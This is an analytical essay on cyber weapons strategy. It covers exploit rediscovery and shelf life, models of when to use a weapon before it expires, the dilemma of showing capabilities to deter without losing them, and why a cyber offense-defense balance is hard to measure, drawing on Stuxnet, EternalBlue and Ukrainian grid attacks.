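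Within a month of the original report, someone else had reported 6.9 per cent of the Chrome flaws and 13.9 per cent of the Android flaws, a rate many times faster than in the BUSBY data. The two studies are hard to combine because each has its own bias. Herr and colleagues could count a second report only until the maker issued a patch, since few people report a flaw that is already fixed, so their rates are too low. For open source projects, that period could be as short as a week. But the flaws that many people hunt for rewards may be easier to find than those in a government's stock. Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes, told Herr and colleagues that researchers rediscovered 16.9 per cent of its most severe flaws, compared with 28.1 and 25.8 per cent in the next two categories.

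The Shadow Brokers leak of US National Security Agency exploits gives one small glimpse of a government's own stock. It included five serious vulnerabilities, one of which other attackers already had and which had been patched. Herr and colleagues warn against reading much into that 20 per cent, because nobody outside the agency knows what share of its stock leaked.

If overlap is really low, a government learns little about a rival's arsenal from its own. Two states could hold hundreds of exploits against the same software with few in common, so a state that patched the flaws it knew about would do little to disarm its rival. Neither study compares two governments' stocks directly, but the low yearly overlap rate among the secretly held flaws suggests that the stocks would have little in common.

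### Why one use need not end a weapon's life

People often describe cyber weapons as single-use. *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons* (Hall and Rowe, 2018) draws on Smeets to distinguish single-use weapons from perishable ones. A single-use weapon stops working because its first use leads to a patch, while a perishable one gradually loses its effect even if nobody uses it.

They argue that using a weapon once makes it useless only if a long series of steps follows. The victim must notice the attack, which may take months if the effects are subtle. Someone must then work out which flaw the attackers used, perhaps from code designed to erase its own traces. The software's maker must write a patch and test it, because a hasty fix can break other programs or introduce new flaws. Finally, every user must install the patch. Until all of this has happened, the attacker can use the weapon again,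 including against targets that have not heard about the attack.

Noticing the attack can take the longest. Hall and Rowe cite a study by Bilge and Dumitras, which found that zero-day attacks lasted 312 days on average before discovery, ranging from 19 days to 30 months. According to Hall's thesis, the study identified only 18 zero-day flaws, in records from 11 million computers, so the average is rough. Bilge and Dumitras also found that once the public knew about a flaw, the number of attacks using it initially rose by as much as 100,000 times.

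EternalBlue, an exploit for Microsoft Windows, shows how long a weapon can work after a fix exists. Microsoft released the patch on 14 March 2017, and the exploit became public a month later. It was one of the leaked National Security Agency tools that, as Stevens recounts in *Technologies and Time Tempers*, North Korea used in the WannaCry ransomware attacks. Those attacks began on 12 May, almost two months after the patch. On 12 July, after worldwide news coverage, a scan still found 50,000 exposed systems.

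By any strict definition, EternalBlue had expired before WannaCry began, because it was no longer secret, a zero-day, or exclusive to the agency that had held it. It still worked because its targets had not installed the patch. Hall and Rowe report a similar delay with Heartbleed. About half of the 600,000 websites at risk had not applied the patch two months after its release, and nearly three years later a search found almost 200,000 devices still vulnerable. Many users switch off automatic updates because they find them disruptive.

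Military and government networks should be quicker to update than home users, as Hall and Rowe acknowledge, but an intruder may get in if one administrator fails to install one patch. A weapon therefore expires at different times against different targets, and may still work against a provincial water company after it has stopped working against a well-run defence ministry.

Governments seem to handle expiry differently. *Crash exploit and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025) finds that American buyers put a high value on accuracy, trust and stealth, and so favour expensive zero-days. Chinese agencies make exploits last longer by putting more resources into them and continuing to use them as "n-days", flaws the software's maker already knows about. If the two countries held identical exploits, their zero-day counts would match, but the Chinese stock would last longer because its owners would keep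 using it against targets that are slow to patch.

### When to use a weapon that may expire

A cyber weapon may stop working while its owner waits to use it, but using it now may leave the owner without it in a later war. Axelrod and Iliev (2014) built a simple model of this dilemma in *Timing of cyber conflict*. In their model, a weapon's persistence, P, is the chance that it will still work next year if unused, and its stealth, S, is the chance that it will still work next year if used. The owner knows how much is at stake today and how often high stakes arise, but cannot predict when they will.

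The owner's policy is a threshold: use the weapon only if the stakes are at least this high. A low threshold means frequent use for modest gains, and a high one means rare use for large gains. Let p be the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year, G the average gain when they do, and w a discount factor, which reflects that a gain next year is worth less than the same gain today. The value of the weapon, V, is then

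V = p(G + wSV) + (1 − p)wPV

The first term covers the years when the owner uses the weapon, takes the gain and keeps the weapon with probability S. The second covers the years when the owner holds back and keeps it with probability P. Collecting the terms in V gives

V = pG / (1 − pwS − (1 − p)wP)

Suppose that w is 0.9 and S is 0.3, so the weapon usually stops working after use. One policy is to use it in half of all years for an average gain of 5 (p = 0.5, G = 5). Another is to wait for the one year in ten when the gain is 20 (p = 0.1, G = 20). If the weapon keeps well when unused (P = 0.9), frequent use is worth 2.5 / 0.46, or about 5.4, and waiting is worth 2 / 0.244, or about 8.2. If P is only 0.5, frequent use is worth about 3.9 and waiting about 3.5. The two policies are worth the same when P is about 0.62.

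The average life of 6.9 years in the RAND data implies a P of about 0.87 for a single flaw, if the risk is constant. But a weapon may need several flaws at once. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, relied on four zero-days. If each had a P of 0.87 and they failed independently, the chance that all four would survive a year was 0.87⁴, or about 0.57.

| Weapon | P | Value of frequent use | Value of waiting |
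|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps very well | 0.90 | 5.4 | 8.2 |
| Needs one typical zero-day | 0.87 | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| Needs four typical zero-days | 0.57 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| Expires quickly | 0.50 | 3.9 | 3.5 |

On these numbers, the owner of a weapon that relies on one typical flaw should wait, while the owner of one that relies on four should use it early. A sophisticated weapon may need to be used sooner than a simple one because more of its parts can fail. The calculation omits the foothold and the payload, which can also expire, so real values of P are probably even lower.

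Stealth has the opposite effect on timing. If P stays at 0.9 but S rises from 0.3 to 0.8, frequent use is worth 10.6 and waiting is worth 10.1, so the owner should use the weapon often instead of saving it for a rare occasion. A tool that copies documents unnoticed has much higher stealth than one that blacks out a city. This fits Smeets's suggestion that expiry may explain why states deploy cyber weapons much less often than espionage tools.

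Axelrod and Iliev apply the model to real cases. They judge that Stuxnet had low persistence, because it relied on four zero-days, and good stealth, because it went undetected for 17 months. The stakes were also high, so under the model it was best to use Stuxnet immediately, which is apparently what happened. Soon after Stuxnet became public, Iran attacked the oil company Saudi Aramco and hit 30,000 workstations. That attack had little stealth, and errors in the code suggested haste, but the Iranian government presumably thought it urgent to show that it was not passive. China's everyday espionage often has only moderate stealth against vigilant targets, but it can continue because many targets are careless.

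Axelrod and Iliev estimated stealth, persistence and stakes in these cases after they knew what had happened, which makes it easy to find values that fit. They identify one decision that the model does not support, although it concerns trade rather than computers. In 2010 China stopped exporting rare-earth minerals to Japan during a dispute over a detained fishing captain. Japan released him within three days, but importing countries then invested in other sources, and China lost a means of pressure that might have lasted for years.

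A blog post from the University of Kent criticised the model because it requires users to guess probabilities and put a number on the effect of an attack, which may be impossible. That criticism is fair if the model is used to calculate exact answers. The model is more useful for showing the direction of an effect, such as that greater persistence favours waiting and greater stealth favours use. Axelrod and Iliev also accept that the model covers only one side's decision, and that a fuller account would have to include a rival making the same calculation.

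Axelrod and Iliev point out that a state would be wrong to judge its vulnerability by the attacks it sees when little is at stake, since rivals may be saving their best weapons. Indices that count known attacks have a similar flaw, because a state with many durable weapons has the most reason to hold them back.

### How AI changes shelf life

AI makes it easier to search for flaws. Axelrod and Iliev worked out the effects of a more intensive search in 2014, with the growing market for zero-days in mind. More searching makes it more likely that someone else will find a given flaw, so persistence falls, owners use their weapons sooner and at lower stakes, and the price of each exploit drops. Their reasoning applies equally when software does the searching. In the worked example, lowering P from 0.9 to 0.5 was enough to make a weapon worth using at once instead of saving.

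Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, asked more broadly how AI would affect cyber conflict. He collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage, nine that defenders do, and 48 further propositions about the character of the field, and considered how each might change at different levels of AI ability. The propositions include claims that capabilities are transitory, that superiority is fleeting, and that states can rapidly regenerate what they lose. He concluded that no single answer covers the whole field, and that AI will strengthen some features, weaken others and leave some unchanged. He calls his assessments preliminary, but he expects some of AI's earliest and largest effects to be in cyber conflict, because the field is already digital and AI systems can generate useful training data by experimenting.

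Replacing expired weapons faster could offset much of the loss of persistence. Ablon and Bogart found that developers needed a median of 22 days to turn a known flaw into a working exploit, and that 71 per cent of exploits took a month or less. If AI shortens that time and also finds new flaws, the owner loses less when a weapon stops working. In the model, quick replacement has the same effect as high stealth, since the owner is likely to have something usable next year either way. Shorter persistence and faster replacement both favour early use. They also shift the advantage that Smeets saw for great powers, from states with large stocks or many specialists towards those with the best AI models and the computing power to run them.

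Defenders can use the same tools. A software maker can search its own code before release and fix the flaws it finds, so rivals can't stockpile them. How much this helps depends on how many flaws there are. Ablon and Bogart suggest that rediscovery may be low either because flaws are so numerous that two searchers rarely find the same one, or because they are so hard to find that few searchers find any. If they are numerous, fixing one leaves an attacker with many others, and only a very thorough search would change the balance. Axelrod and Iliev cite counts of more than 400 serious problems in Firefox and more than 800 in Chrome over three years, and note that new versions keep adding features that bring new flaws. Makers would have to repeat the search with every release.

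AI does less to speed up the last step, in which users install the patch. Lohn lists defenders' need for reliability and their heavier bureaucracy among attackers' advantages, and both slow installation. A hospital that tests every update for three weeks will still take three weeks even if the maker writes the patch in an hour. The patch also draws attention to the flaw. Hall and Rowe report that in November 2014 an exploit for one Windows flaw appeared the day after Microsoft released the fix, and there was evidence of its use two days later. If AI speeds up discovery and patching but not installation, zero-days will expire sooner, while the supply of n-days, flaws that are publicly known but still open somewhere, may grow. That would suit states that already make heavy use of n-days and widen the gap between well-run networks and neglected ones.

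It would also make one part of the balance easier to see. Anyone can scan for systems that lack a published fix, and the scan for EternalBlue covered 80 million internet addresses. But such a scan reaches only machines exposed to the internet, so it misses most of the military systems a rival would care about in a war.

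## Can a state show its cyber weapons without losing them?

A government can also shorten a cyber weapon's life by threatening someone with it. To deter by punishment, it has to persuade a rival that it can do what it threatens, and whatever persuades the rival may also show it what to repair. This disclosure problem rests on four premises:

1. A threat influences a rival only if the rival believes that the state making it can carry it out.
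2. A rival has little reason to believe a bare claim, because outsiders cannot see cyber weapons and a bluff costs almost nothing.
3. Evidence strong enough to convince the rival would point to the flaw, the foothold or at least the system at risk.
4. A rival with that information will fix the flaw or remove the intruder.

If all four hold, a state cannot prove its threat without losing the means to carry it out.

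In *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013), Gartzke describes cyber weapons as "use and lose". He imagines a foreign power that has broken into American communications systems and can switch off mobile phone or military radio networks more or less at will. If it threatened to do so, American leaders would suspect a bluff, and if it demonstrated the ability, they could close some or all of the gaps. He contrasts this with the radar-evading "stealth" aircraft that the United States revealed in the 1990s, which could frighten an opponent and remain useful in combat because countermeasures were slow to develop.

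States withhold some details when they make most military threats. President Nixon reportedly threatened to resume bombing Hanoi to speed up talks on ending the Vietnam War. His officials did not share the bombers' flight plans or bomb loads, and did not need to, because American aircraft had bombed the city recently and its leaders knew what more bombing would mean. But a hacker who withholds the equivalent of a flight plan has very little left to show.

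Anonymity makes the difficulty worse because, as Gartzke pointed out, a victim cannot concede to an attacker it cannot identify. An attacker that does win a concession may still lose it, since the victim can fix its systems and then break its promise, and the attacker cannot show that it could strike again.

Gartzke inferred that states will be tempted to use cyber attacks rather than threaten them. Japan faced a similar choice in 1941. Warning the United States would have ruined the attack on Pearl Harbor, and Japan did not tell even its own diplomats about it. But Gartzke doubted that cyber attacks would achieve much alone, because victims can repair most of the damage quickly. An attacker would have to follow up with conventional force while the other side was still disrupted, so he expected cyber attacks to appeal most to strong states facing weaker ones.

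A state that cannot threaten to use a cyber weapon can instead keep it secret for a war. In Axelrod and Iliev's model of timing, a state should often do this if the weapon is likely to stay usable. Gartzke's inference is therefore strongest for weapons that will soon stop working even if unused.

### When proof strengthens a threat

A little arithmetic shows how much depends on the speed of repair. Let q be the chance, in the rival's estimate, that a state has a working weapon before the state proves anything. Let r be the chance that the weapon still works after the state has proved it and the rival has responded. If the weapon would do damage D, the rival expects to lose qD before the proof and rD after it. Proof strengthens the threat only if

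r > q

Suppose that a country would lose 100 points if its phone network went down and 30 if it gave way to a demand. Its leaders think there is a 20 per cent chance that the hackers can take the network down, so they expect to lose 20 by refusing, and they refuse. The hackers then prove they can do it, the country's engineers work on fixing the weakness, and the chance that the attack would still succeed falls to 10 per cent. The expected loss from refusing is now 10, half what it was before the proof. If the weakness lay in equipment that takes years to replace, the chance might still be 60 per cent, and the leaders would give way.

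Gartzke's argument amounts to claiming that r is nearly always small for cyber weapons and close to 1 for stealth aircraft. The formula also implies that states with a fearsome reputation gain least from proof, because their q is already high. The formula leaves out the owner's loss of a weapon it might need in a war.

### Green and Long's test

*Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2020) considers both sides of that trade-off for clandestine capabilities, which depend on a weakness that the adversary could remove if it knew about it. The title of *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) comes from the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a device that will destroy all life if anyone attacks the country, but tells no one.

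In *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities*, a 2021 International Security podcast, Long explains that a state deciding whether to reveal a capability should ask how unique it is and how easily the adversary could fix the weakness it exploits. Losing one of several ways to do a job matters less than losing the only one. If the weakness takes years to fix, the capability stays useful long after the adversary learns of it.

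| | The adversary can fix the weakness quickly | The adversary can fix it only slowly |
|---|---|---|
| The only way to do the job | Conceal | Depends on the case |
| One of several ways | Depends on the case | Reveal |

Their example of a capability to conceal is CANOPY WING, an alleged American programme of the early 1980s to interfere with the Soviet command system, including control of nuclear forces. It is known from East German intelligence sources. The Soviet military could probably have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily, so the United States gave no hint of the programme. By contrast, after the Soviet Union shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 in 1983, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet air defence communications to show that Moscow was lying. The United States had other ways of listening, and changing the procedures and encryption would have been expensive for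 a Soviet service that resisted reform.

American policy on tracking Soviet submarines changed as the answers to these questions changed. In the 1960s the United States could find Soviet missile submarines, had few other sources of such good warning of a major war, and expected the Soviet navy to catch up quickly if it learned this. It kept the capability secret until John Walker, a spy in the US Navy, revealed it to the Soviets. The Soviet Union then built longer-range missiles and kept its submarines close to home, where it could protect them. By the 1980s the United States had recovered some of its ability to track them and was confident that Soviet shipyards would struggle to build quiet submarines whatever they knew. Naval chiefs began to discuss submarine tracking openly in Congress. A former official told Green and Long that the aim was to convince the Soviets that catching up would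 be too hard.

Long judges that this worked fairly well, although the effect of a few speeches is hard to separate from the many other pressures on the Soviet Union at the time. He thinks showing a capability is less useful in a crisis, because an adversary may back down, fix the weaknesses it has just learned about and return to the dispute two years later. In peacetime, a state has a better chance of causing a lasting change, such as in what the adversary chooses to build.

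A state may also show what a weapon does while hiding how it works. Green and Long report that in the 1980s the United States apparently let Soviet intelligence learn that stealth aircraft worked while feeding it false information about the technology. As late as 1988, the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter them. Gartzke attributes the durability of stealth to how hard it is to counter, but if Green and Long are right, deception also helped.

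Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, argues that a state can generally show a capability without revealing the hardware behind it, because a capability is the ability to do something and the hardware is only the means. For example, a navy can convince others that it can sink ships at a certain distance without publishing its missile's design. He adds that secrecy can make forces less effective, because crews who never practise openly with a weapon may use it badly.

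Holmes's advice is harder to follow in cyberspace. A navy that learns the range of an enemy missile still has to sail within that range, but a telephone company that learns hackers can switch off its exchanges knows which machines to search and may find the weakness without further help.

### One exploit and a whole force

Under Green and Long's test, a state should hide a zero-day exploit for the gateway of one foreign power company if the exploit is its only way in and the company installs patches quickly. If the state has twenty exploits for the same software, losing one matters less, since a patch for one would probably leave most of the others working.

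Revealing a foothold is riskier than revealing an exploit. A company that finds one intruder will usually search its whole network, and may find others that got in by different routes. A state that reveals one foothold can therefore lose several, however many it has in reserve.

An exploit for an old flaw in equipment that a utility cannot easily replace is at the other end of the table. Other countries probably have the same exploit, and the flaw could take years to fix. A state could reveal that it had this exploit without losing much, but doing so would impress few people, since criminals could have it too.

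A whole cyber force passes the test easily. A rival cannot patch several thousand trained people, a recruitment system and twenty years of experience. It can improve its general defences, but it already had reason to do that. But showing that a force exists does not prove that the force can switch off any particular phone network. In the formula, the display raises q a little for every possible target and leaves r unchanged.

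### Announcing the organisation

Britain tried this on 19 November 2020, when the prime minister, Boris Johnson, publicly acknowledged the National Cyber Force. It had been operating since April, according to ITPro's *UK gov finally unveils its new National Cyber Force*. The government's announcement, *National Cyber Force Transforms country's cyber capabilities to protect UK*, listed the agencies involved and gave examples of what the force might do, such as stopping a terrorist's phone from working or protecting military aircraft from enemy weapons. The head of Strategic Command, the military's lead on cyber, called it a growing capability to "deter our adversaries". Steed's *The National Cyber Force* (2021) reports initial estimates of £250 million in funding and a hoped-for strength of 3,000 people within a decade. Russian or Iranian officials could not learn from any of this which of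 their systems to repair.

The National Cyber Force is more cautious about deterrence than the general was. *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice* (2023) describes the force's principles and methods, and suggests that this openness may contribute to deterrence. But it accepts that there is limited evidence for cyber operations as a main contributor, and gives them a supporting role. The force generally does not acknowledge individual operations, partly because doing so could help adversaries build better defences. Sometimes it does not even want the target to realise that a cyber operation caused its problems, so the operation cannot serve as a warning even if it succeeds.

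The force also says it prefers to develop "blocks of capability" that it can reuse against different targets with little adjustment. This is efficient, but a state loses more by exposing a reusable tool than one built for a single job, because a defender who studies it may protect many other targets.

The National Cyber Force has become more open about itself, but outsiders still know little about what it can do. In *New Thinking on UK Cyber Effects*, a collection that the force funded, MacColl, De Angelis and colleagues (2026) welcome the greater transparency but say that researchers still face an "almost complete lack of primary evidence" on British operations. According to RUSI's *Evaluating the National Cyber Force's 'Responsible Cyber Power in Practice'*, the force rejects deterrence by punishment, while deterrence by denial is implicit in its approach. If so, the disclosure problem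 matters less to Britain than to a state that relies on threats, because making hostile operations fail does not require anyone to believe a threat.

Kostyuk (2021), in *Deterrence in the Cyber Realm*, used a game-theoretic model to ask whether states can deter attacks with public cyber institutions, which are visible efforts meant to signal how capable a country is. She concluded that middle powers can use them to discourage seriously damaging attacks, but only to a limited degree, because they affect only adversaries susceptible to the costs such institutions create. She also found that weak states overspend on these institutions to look strong, and strong states overspend so that nobody takes them for weak states pretending, which leaves both with less cyber capacity overall.

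Her result casts doubt on the cyber power indices. The Belfer index, for example, counts military cyber staff and published strategies, which a state would inflate if it wanted to look stronger than it was. Kostyuk's evidence, from election interference campaigns, shows that the model is plausible but not that governments actually overspend in this way.

Vague signals may also provoke attacks. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2019) modelled a defender who can signal an ability to retaliate but cannot be sure who attacked. In some outcomes a noisy signal deters the attacker, but in another the defender gains from a signal that leads the attacker to attack more.

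### Claiming an attack afterwards

A state loses less by showing a cyber weapon it has already used, because the victim may be about to patch the flaw anyway. In Good Authority, the political scientists Michael Poznansky and Evan Perkoski argue that states sometimes claim responsibility for attacks because a record of success makes later threats more believable, even if the old tool no longer works.

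They also expect states to make such claims in private. A state that boasts publicly is easy to retaliate against, and a victim that can keep the attack quiet has less need to respond. At a hearing in February 2018, Senator Angus King complained that deterrence does not work unless the other side knows about it, and cited *Dr. Strangelove*. Mike Pompeo, then director of the CIA, replied that the adversary had to know but the whole world did not. President Obama had similarly said after the 2016 election that some of the American response to Russian interference would be visible only to the Russians.

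Whether a state wants credit for a cyberattack depends on its purpose. Perkoski said in UConn Today's *Claiming Credit for Cyberattacks* that Russia had little to gain from claiming its interference in 2016, because it wanted to influence events and doubt about its role made a firm American response harder. An attacker that wants to change a government's behaviour has more reason to claim credit.

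Reputation gives a rival a reason to believe a bare claim, contrary to the second premise, but it does not show that the next weapon exists. Maintaining a reputation can also mean losing weapons, since, as Goines (2017) warns, overt use can make a weapon useless even as it adds to deterrence. Private claims inform only the rival that receives them, and Poznansky and Perkoski admit that outsiders cannot easily tell whether this kind of deterrence is working.

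### Implants that the rival finds

A state can also let a rival find an implant, which is code hidden in the rival's network. The rival will remove it but will wonder how many others it has missed. Perkovich and Levite report that some observers credit the Stuxnet operation with helping to persuade Iran to accept limits on its nuclear programme. On this view, the loss of about a thousand centrifuges mattered less than the discovery that foreigners had got inside, which made Iranian leaders worry about whether they could build a bomb in secret. The evidence is only what observers believe about the motives of a secretive government. But if they are right, exposure added to the operation's effect, even though it ended the weapon's usefulness at Natanz.

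Attackers sometimes leave traces deliberately. *The Damoclean sword of offensive cyber*, a 2019 journal article, describes a Russian cyberattack that cut power to a quarter of a million people in western Ukraine, and says the attackers left "calling cards" so that the victims would know who was responsible. Exactly a month earlier, bombs had damaged the power line that supplied most of Crimea's electricity from Ukraine. The article adds that a cyber weapon can demonstrate harm without causing it, and that an attacker could alternately apply and relax pressure by using reversible effects, such as blocking access to a computer system.

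These signals are hard for the victim to interpret because spying, preparation for an attack and a deliberate warning all look much alike. To clear up the doubt, the intruder would have to admit to the intrusion, or the victim would have to reveal that it had noticed. Perkovich and Levite say that either step would involve acute dilemmas. In 2019, after the *New York Times* reported on American operations against Russian critical infrastructure, a commentary in War on the Rocks questioned whether such escalation would have the desired effect.

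The owner of an implant may not know how strong its own threat is. *The Damoclean sword* notes that a hidden implant cannot report back without risking discovery, so the attacker cannot be sure it still works until using it. A government could therefore unknowingly threaten to use an implant that no longer works.

### How much harm does exposure do?

All of these replies involve exposing something, and in August 2017 two scholars disagreed about how much harm follows. They argued about blowback, the harmful reaction after an operation becomes public. Neither asked whether a secret weapon can deter, though their exchange is sometimes applied to that question.

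Rovner (2017), in *Are Cyber Weapons Too Dangerous to Use?*, drew on research with the computer scientist Tyler Moore into the aftermath of Stuxnet's discovery and Edward Snowden's leak of US National Security Agency documents. Internet users kept logging on in record numbers, companies stayed online and spent more on defence, and most states kept cooperating with the United States on cyber security. Rovner concluded that fear of extensive, lasting collateral damage need not discourage officials from offensive operations, though he called the data immature and incomplete.

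Buchanan (2017), in *Cyber-Operations and the Misunderstood Doomsday Machine*, replied that Stuxnet was a poor case to generalise from, because its creators had taken unusual care to limit the damage. He also thought Rovner was measuring the wrong things, since shopping and photo sharing show little about what governments fear. China had cited the agency's activities as its reason for leaving talks with the United States. Technology companies had begun to encrypt more of their products by default, and many countries had announced their own cyber commands.

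Buchanan has the stronger argument about disclosure. Snowden's documents gave the United States a greater reputation for cyber power than any speech could have. In response, rivals and companies made spying harder, and some governments copied the Americans. Buchanan warned that causes are hard to establish in such a secretive field, so some of these changes might have happened anyway. Even so, they suggest that a reputation for cyber power can make that power harder to use, and that the target of a display may decide to compete.

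### What a state can show

The disclosure problem holds for the weapons that matter most, such as a zero-day or a hidden foothold in a well-run network. It is weaker when repair is slow, or when the state has many substitutes or has already used the weapon. A state can also show general competence without losing it, because a rival cannot patch it, and that competence is enough to persuade other governments that a conflict with the United States or China would bring serious cyber attacks. But the Stimson Center (2025) argues that effective cyber deterrence is mainly a question of political resolve, and no demonstration of hacking skill would show whether a government was willing to retaliate.

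A display of general competence cannot show which of two competent states is stronger. An American official may be certain that China's hackers are formidable, and a Chinese official equally certain about the Americans, while neither knows which side could do more damage next month. Showing a new headquarters or claiming another old operation would not help them, because each already believes that the other is dangerous. To settle the question, they would need a list of each side's working tools and footholds, which both governments have good reason to keep secret.

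## Is there a single cyber balance to measure?

Even if two rival governments published full lists of their working tools and footholds, an analyst would struggle to say who was ahead, because what a tool can do depends on the network it is used against. Bellovin, in *The Economics of Cyberwar*, describes a break-in to a US Navy network, reportedly by Iran. The intruders seem to have used SQL injection, a technique common among criminals in which an attacker slips database commands into an ordinary web form. It worked because the Navy's systems were old and had little internal security. Bellovin concludes that the skill an attacker needs depends heavily on the target, and that a good defence can stop all but the strongest attackers.

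Rebecca Slayton, who studies the history of computing and defence, built a theory on this dependence. Slayton (2017), in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, was answering the common view that cyberspace favours attackers. Scholars still lean that way, according to Lohn, but without a consensus. People who claim that offence has the advantage may mean that attacking costs less than defending, that it yields more for the same effort, or that whoever moves first gains. Slayton argues that any useful measure has to include what each side stands to gain as well as what it spends:

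attacker's net value = V_A − C_A

defender's net value = V_D − C_D

Here V is what success is worth to each side and C is what each side spends. The balance is the comparison between the two results. A cheap attack that gains nothing is no advantage, and a government may spend a lot on something it badly wants.

In this theory, costs depend on how well each side manages complex technology and how complex its goal is. Slayton's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017) describes a hypothetical race in which attackers and defenders hunt for flaws scattered at random through a system. In a large system, the defenders will probably miss some flaws that the attackers find, so complexity helps the attackers. But defenders can see their whole system, check software before using it and scan it continually, while attackers have only a few ways in. Slayton blames most defensive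 failures so far on bad management.

If costs depend on skill and goals, a single figure for all of cyberspace makes little sense. Slayton therefore treats the balance as dyadic, meaning it exists between a particular pair of opponents, and thinks analysts can assess it only for particular operations. The same attackers could have the advantage over one country but not another, or find it easy to steal a power company's emails but very hard to damage its turbines.

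### What Stuxnet cost

Slayton tested the theory on Stuxnet, the worm that the United States and Israel used against Iran's Natanz plant. In *Author's Response to Article Review 83*, Slayton (2017) estimates that the attackers probably spent hundreds of millions of dollars and Iran only tens of millions. The attackers' greatest expense was intelligence. They needed the detailed settings that controlled pressure in the centrifuges, which engineers often share in person without storing them on a computer. According to the Hear This Idea interview *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, the two countries built a copy of the Natanz installation to test their code, using centrifuges from Gaddafi's Libya.

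According to *A Fierce Domain*, the attackers ruined about a ninth of the plant's 9,000 centrifuges. Slayton puts the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at under three months and calls the operation relatively ineffective.

On cost alone, the defence had the advantage. But Slayton also estimates that each side valued the nuclear programme at around $10 billion a year. If the costs were roughly $300 million for the attackers and $30 million for Iran, and each side could win the full $10 billion, the net value would be $9.70 billion for the attackers and $9.97 billion for Iran. A tenfold difference in cost would change the result by less than 3 per cent. The attackers gained far less than $10 billion, but if delay is worth close to that much per year, a three-month delay is worth up to $2.5 billion, about eight times what they spent. The operation may therefore have been worth its cost even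 though it achieved little.

Slayton says she worked out these rough figures largely to show how uncertain such estimates are. Other estimates are very different. A 2012 master's thesis by Malone found that Stuxnet cost the defence seven dollars for every dollar the attackers spent, the opposite of her result. Cluley, in *Stuxnet*, discusses a report that the worm cost a billion dollars to develop. A reader's comment there quotes Costin Raiu, a former head of research at the security company Kaspersky, as putting it at $20 million. The comment is a weak source, but if Raiu is right, the attackers may have spent less than Iran did.

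Huntley and Shives, in *Strategic Impacts of the Cyber Offense/Defense Balance*, give four reasons why the accounts diverge so much. Budgets are secret, some spending serves both attack and defence, private companies bear part of the cost, and a state would have spent some of the money anyway. For example, it is unclear whether to count the salary of a technician at Natanz who would have been on the payroll without Stuxnet. Full disclosure would remove only the secrecy. Huntley and Shives see some merit in the conventional view that offence has the edge, but they call any claim that one side "dominates" overly simple.

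Stuxnet is also a single case, and probably an unusual one. *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace* (Valeriano, 2017) objected to the choice of Stuxnet and argued that researchers could build good data from public breaches and wargames. Slayton replied that influential cases deserve study even if they are not typical, and that public breaches reveal little about cost because successful intruders rarely describe their failed attempts. In 2015 she had asked an organiser of a US National Security Agency exercise how many attempts a successful breach took. He told her that nobody recorded this, because doing so would distract the participants, and that the exercise was too artificial to provide good data. Slayton's argument about costs is the stronger one, though researchers could presumably design an exercise to collect such data.

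### Speed, intensity and control

Even against a single opponent, what a cyber force can do depends on how much time it has. Maschmeyer argues in *The Subversive Trilemma* that cyber operations involve a three-way trade-off between speed (how soon an operation produces an effect after it starts), intensity (how severe the effects are and how many targets they reach), and control (over the target system and what happens to it). Hackers work inside machines that other people designed, and usually have to stay hidden until they act. If they hurry, they learn less about the system and make more mistakes. If they spread to more machines, they are more likely to be noticed. Precision takes months of study and limits the number of targets. Stuxnet combined intense effects with careful control, and took five years to develop.

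Maschmeyer examined five operations against Ukraine between 2014 and 2017. He attributes four of them to Sandworm, a hacking group in Russian military intelligence.

| Operation | Time taken | Effect | How control held up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 2–3 months | Commission's computers down for several hours or more | Staff restored them from backups before polling day |
| Power companies in western Ukraine, 2015 | 19 months | 230,000 people without electricity | Staff switched to manual control and restored power within six hours |
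| Kyiv power grid, 2016 | 31 months | 203 megawatts lost overnight | Attackers entered wrong addresses; power returned in 75 minutes |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Data destroyed on a scale that measurably affected Ukraine's GDP | The code spread far beyond its targets |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | Minor disruption | The attackers limited its spread |

The two attacks on the electricity supply are the most instructive. Sandworm spent an extra year preparing the second one, and its code could in theory have caused lasting damage to equipment. But the hackers missed that the control system read network addresses in reverse order, so it couldn't process many of their commands. The grid operator had also learned from the previous year and recovered faster, so the second blackout was shorter even though the attackers were more experienced and better prepared.

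Maschmeyer judges that only NotPetya measurably affected the balance of power, and that it did so because the attackers gave up control. The operation also hurt companies around the world, including some in Russia.

Five cases with one attacker and one victim are a thin basis for a general law. The theory is also hard to refute, because Maschmeyer counts failed operations as support whether they were quick or slow. In *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, Healey (2022) objected that the theory ignores several key factors. In his reply, *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, Maschmeyer (2022) maintained that operations tend to become less effective as a government's goals become more important and urgent.

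Smeets makes a similar distinction without the trilemma. He told Hear This Idea that anyone with a hammer can steal a handbag from some parked car on a quiet evening, but stealing one from a particular car at 2 p.m., while someone is driving it, takes planning and a team. Untargeted cyber operations are similarly easy, while those that must produce a specific effect at a specific time are often hard. A ranking of cyber forces would therefore need to specify a time frame. One state might be more dangerous to a rival next week because it already has footholds in the rival's networks, and another more dangerous in three years because it has better engineers.

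### Why missile models have no cyber counterpart

Cold War analysts did produce totals for nuclear arsenals. Nearly all their models reduced nuclear war to distances and areas (Geist 2015, *Deterrence Stability in the Cyber Age*). One common measure, equivalent megatonnage, rated each warhead by the area it could devastate, and analysts could add up the ratings. The devastated area grows with roughly the two-thirds power of explosive yield, so an eight-megaton warhead counts as four one-megaton warheads.

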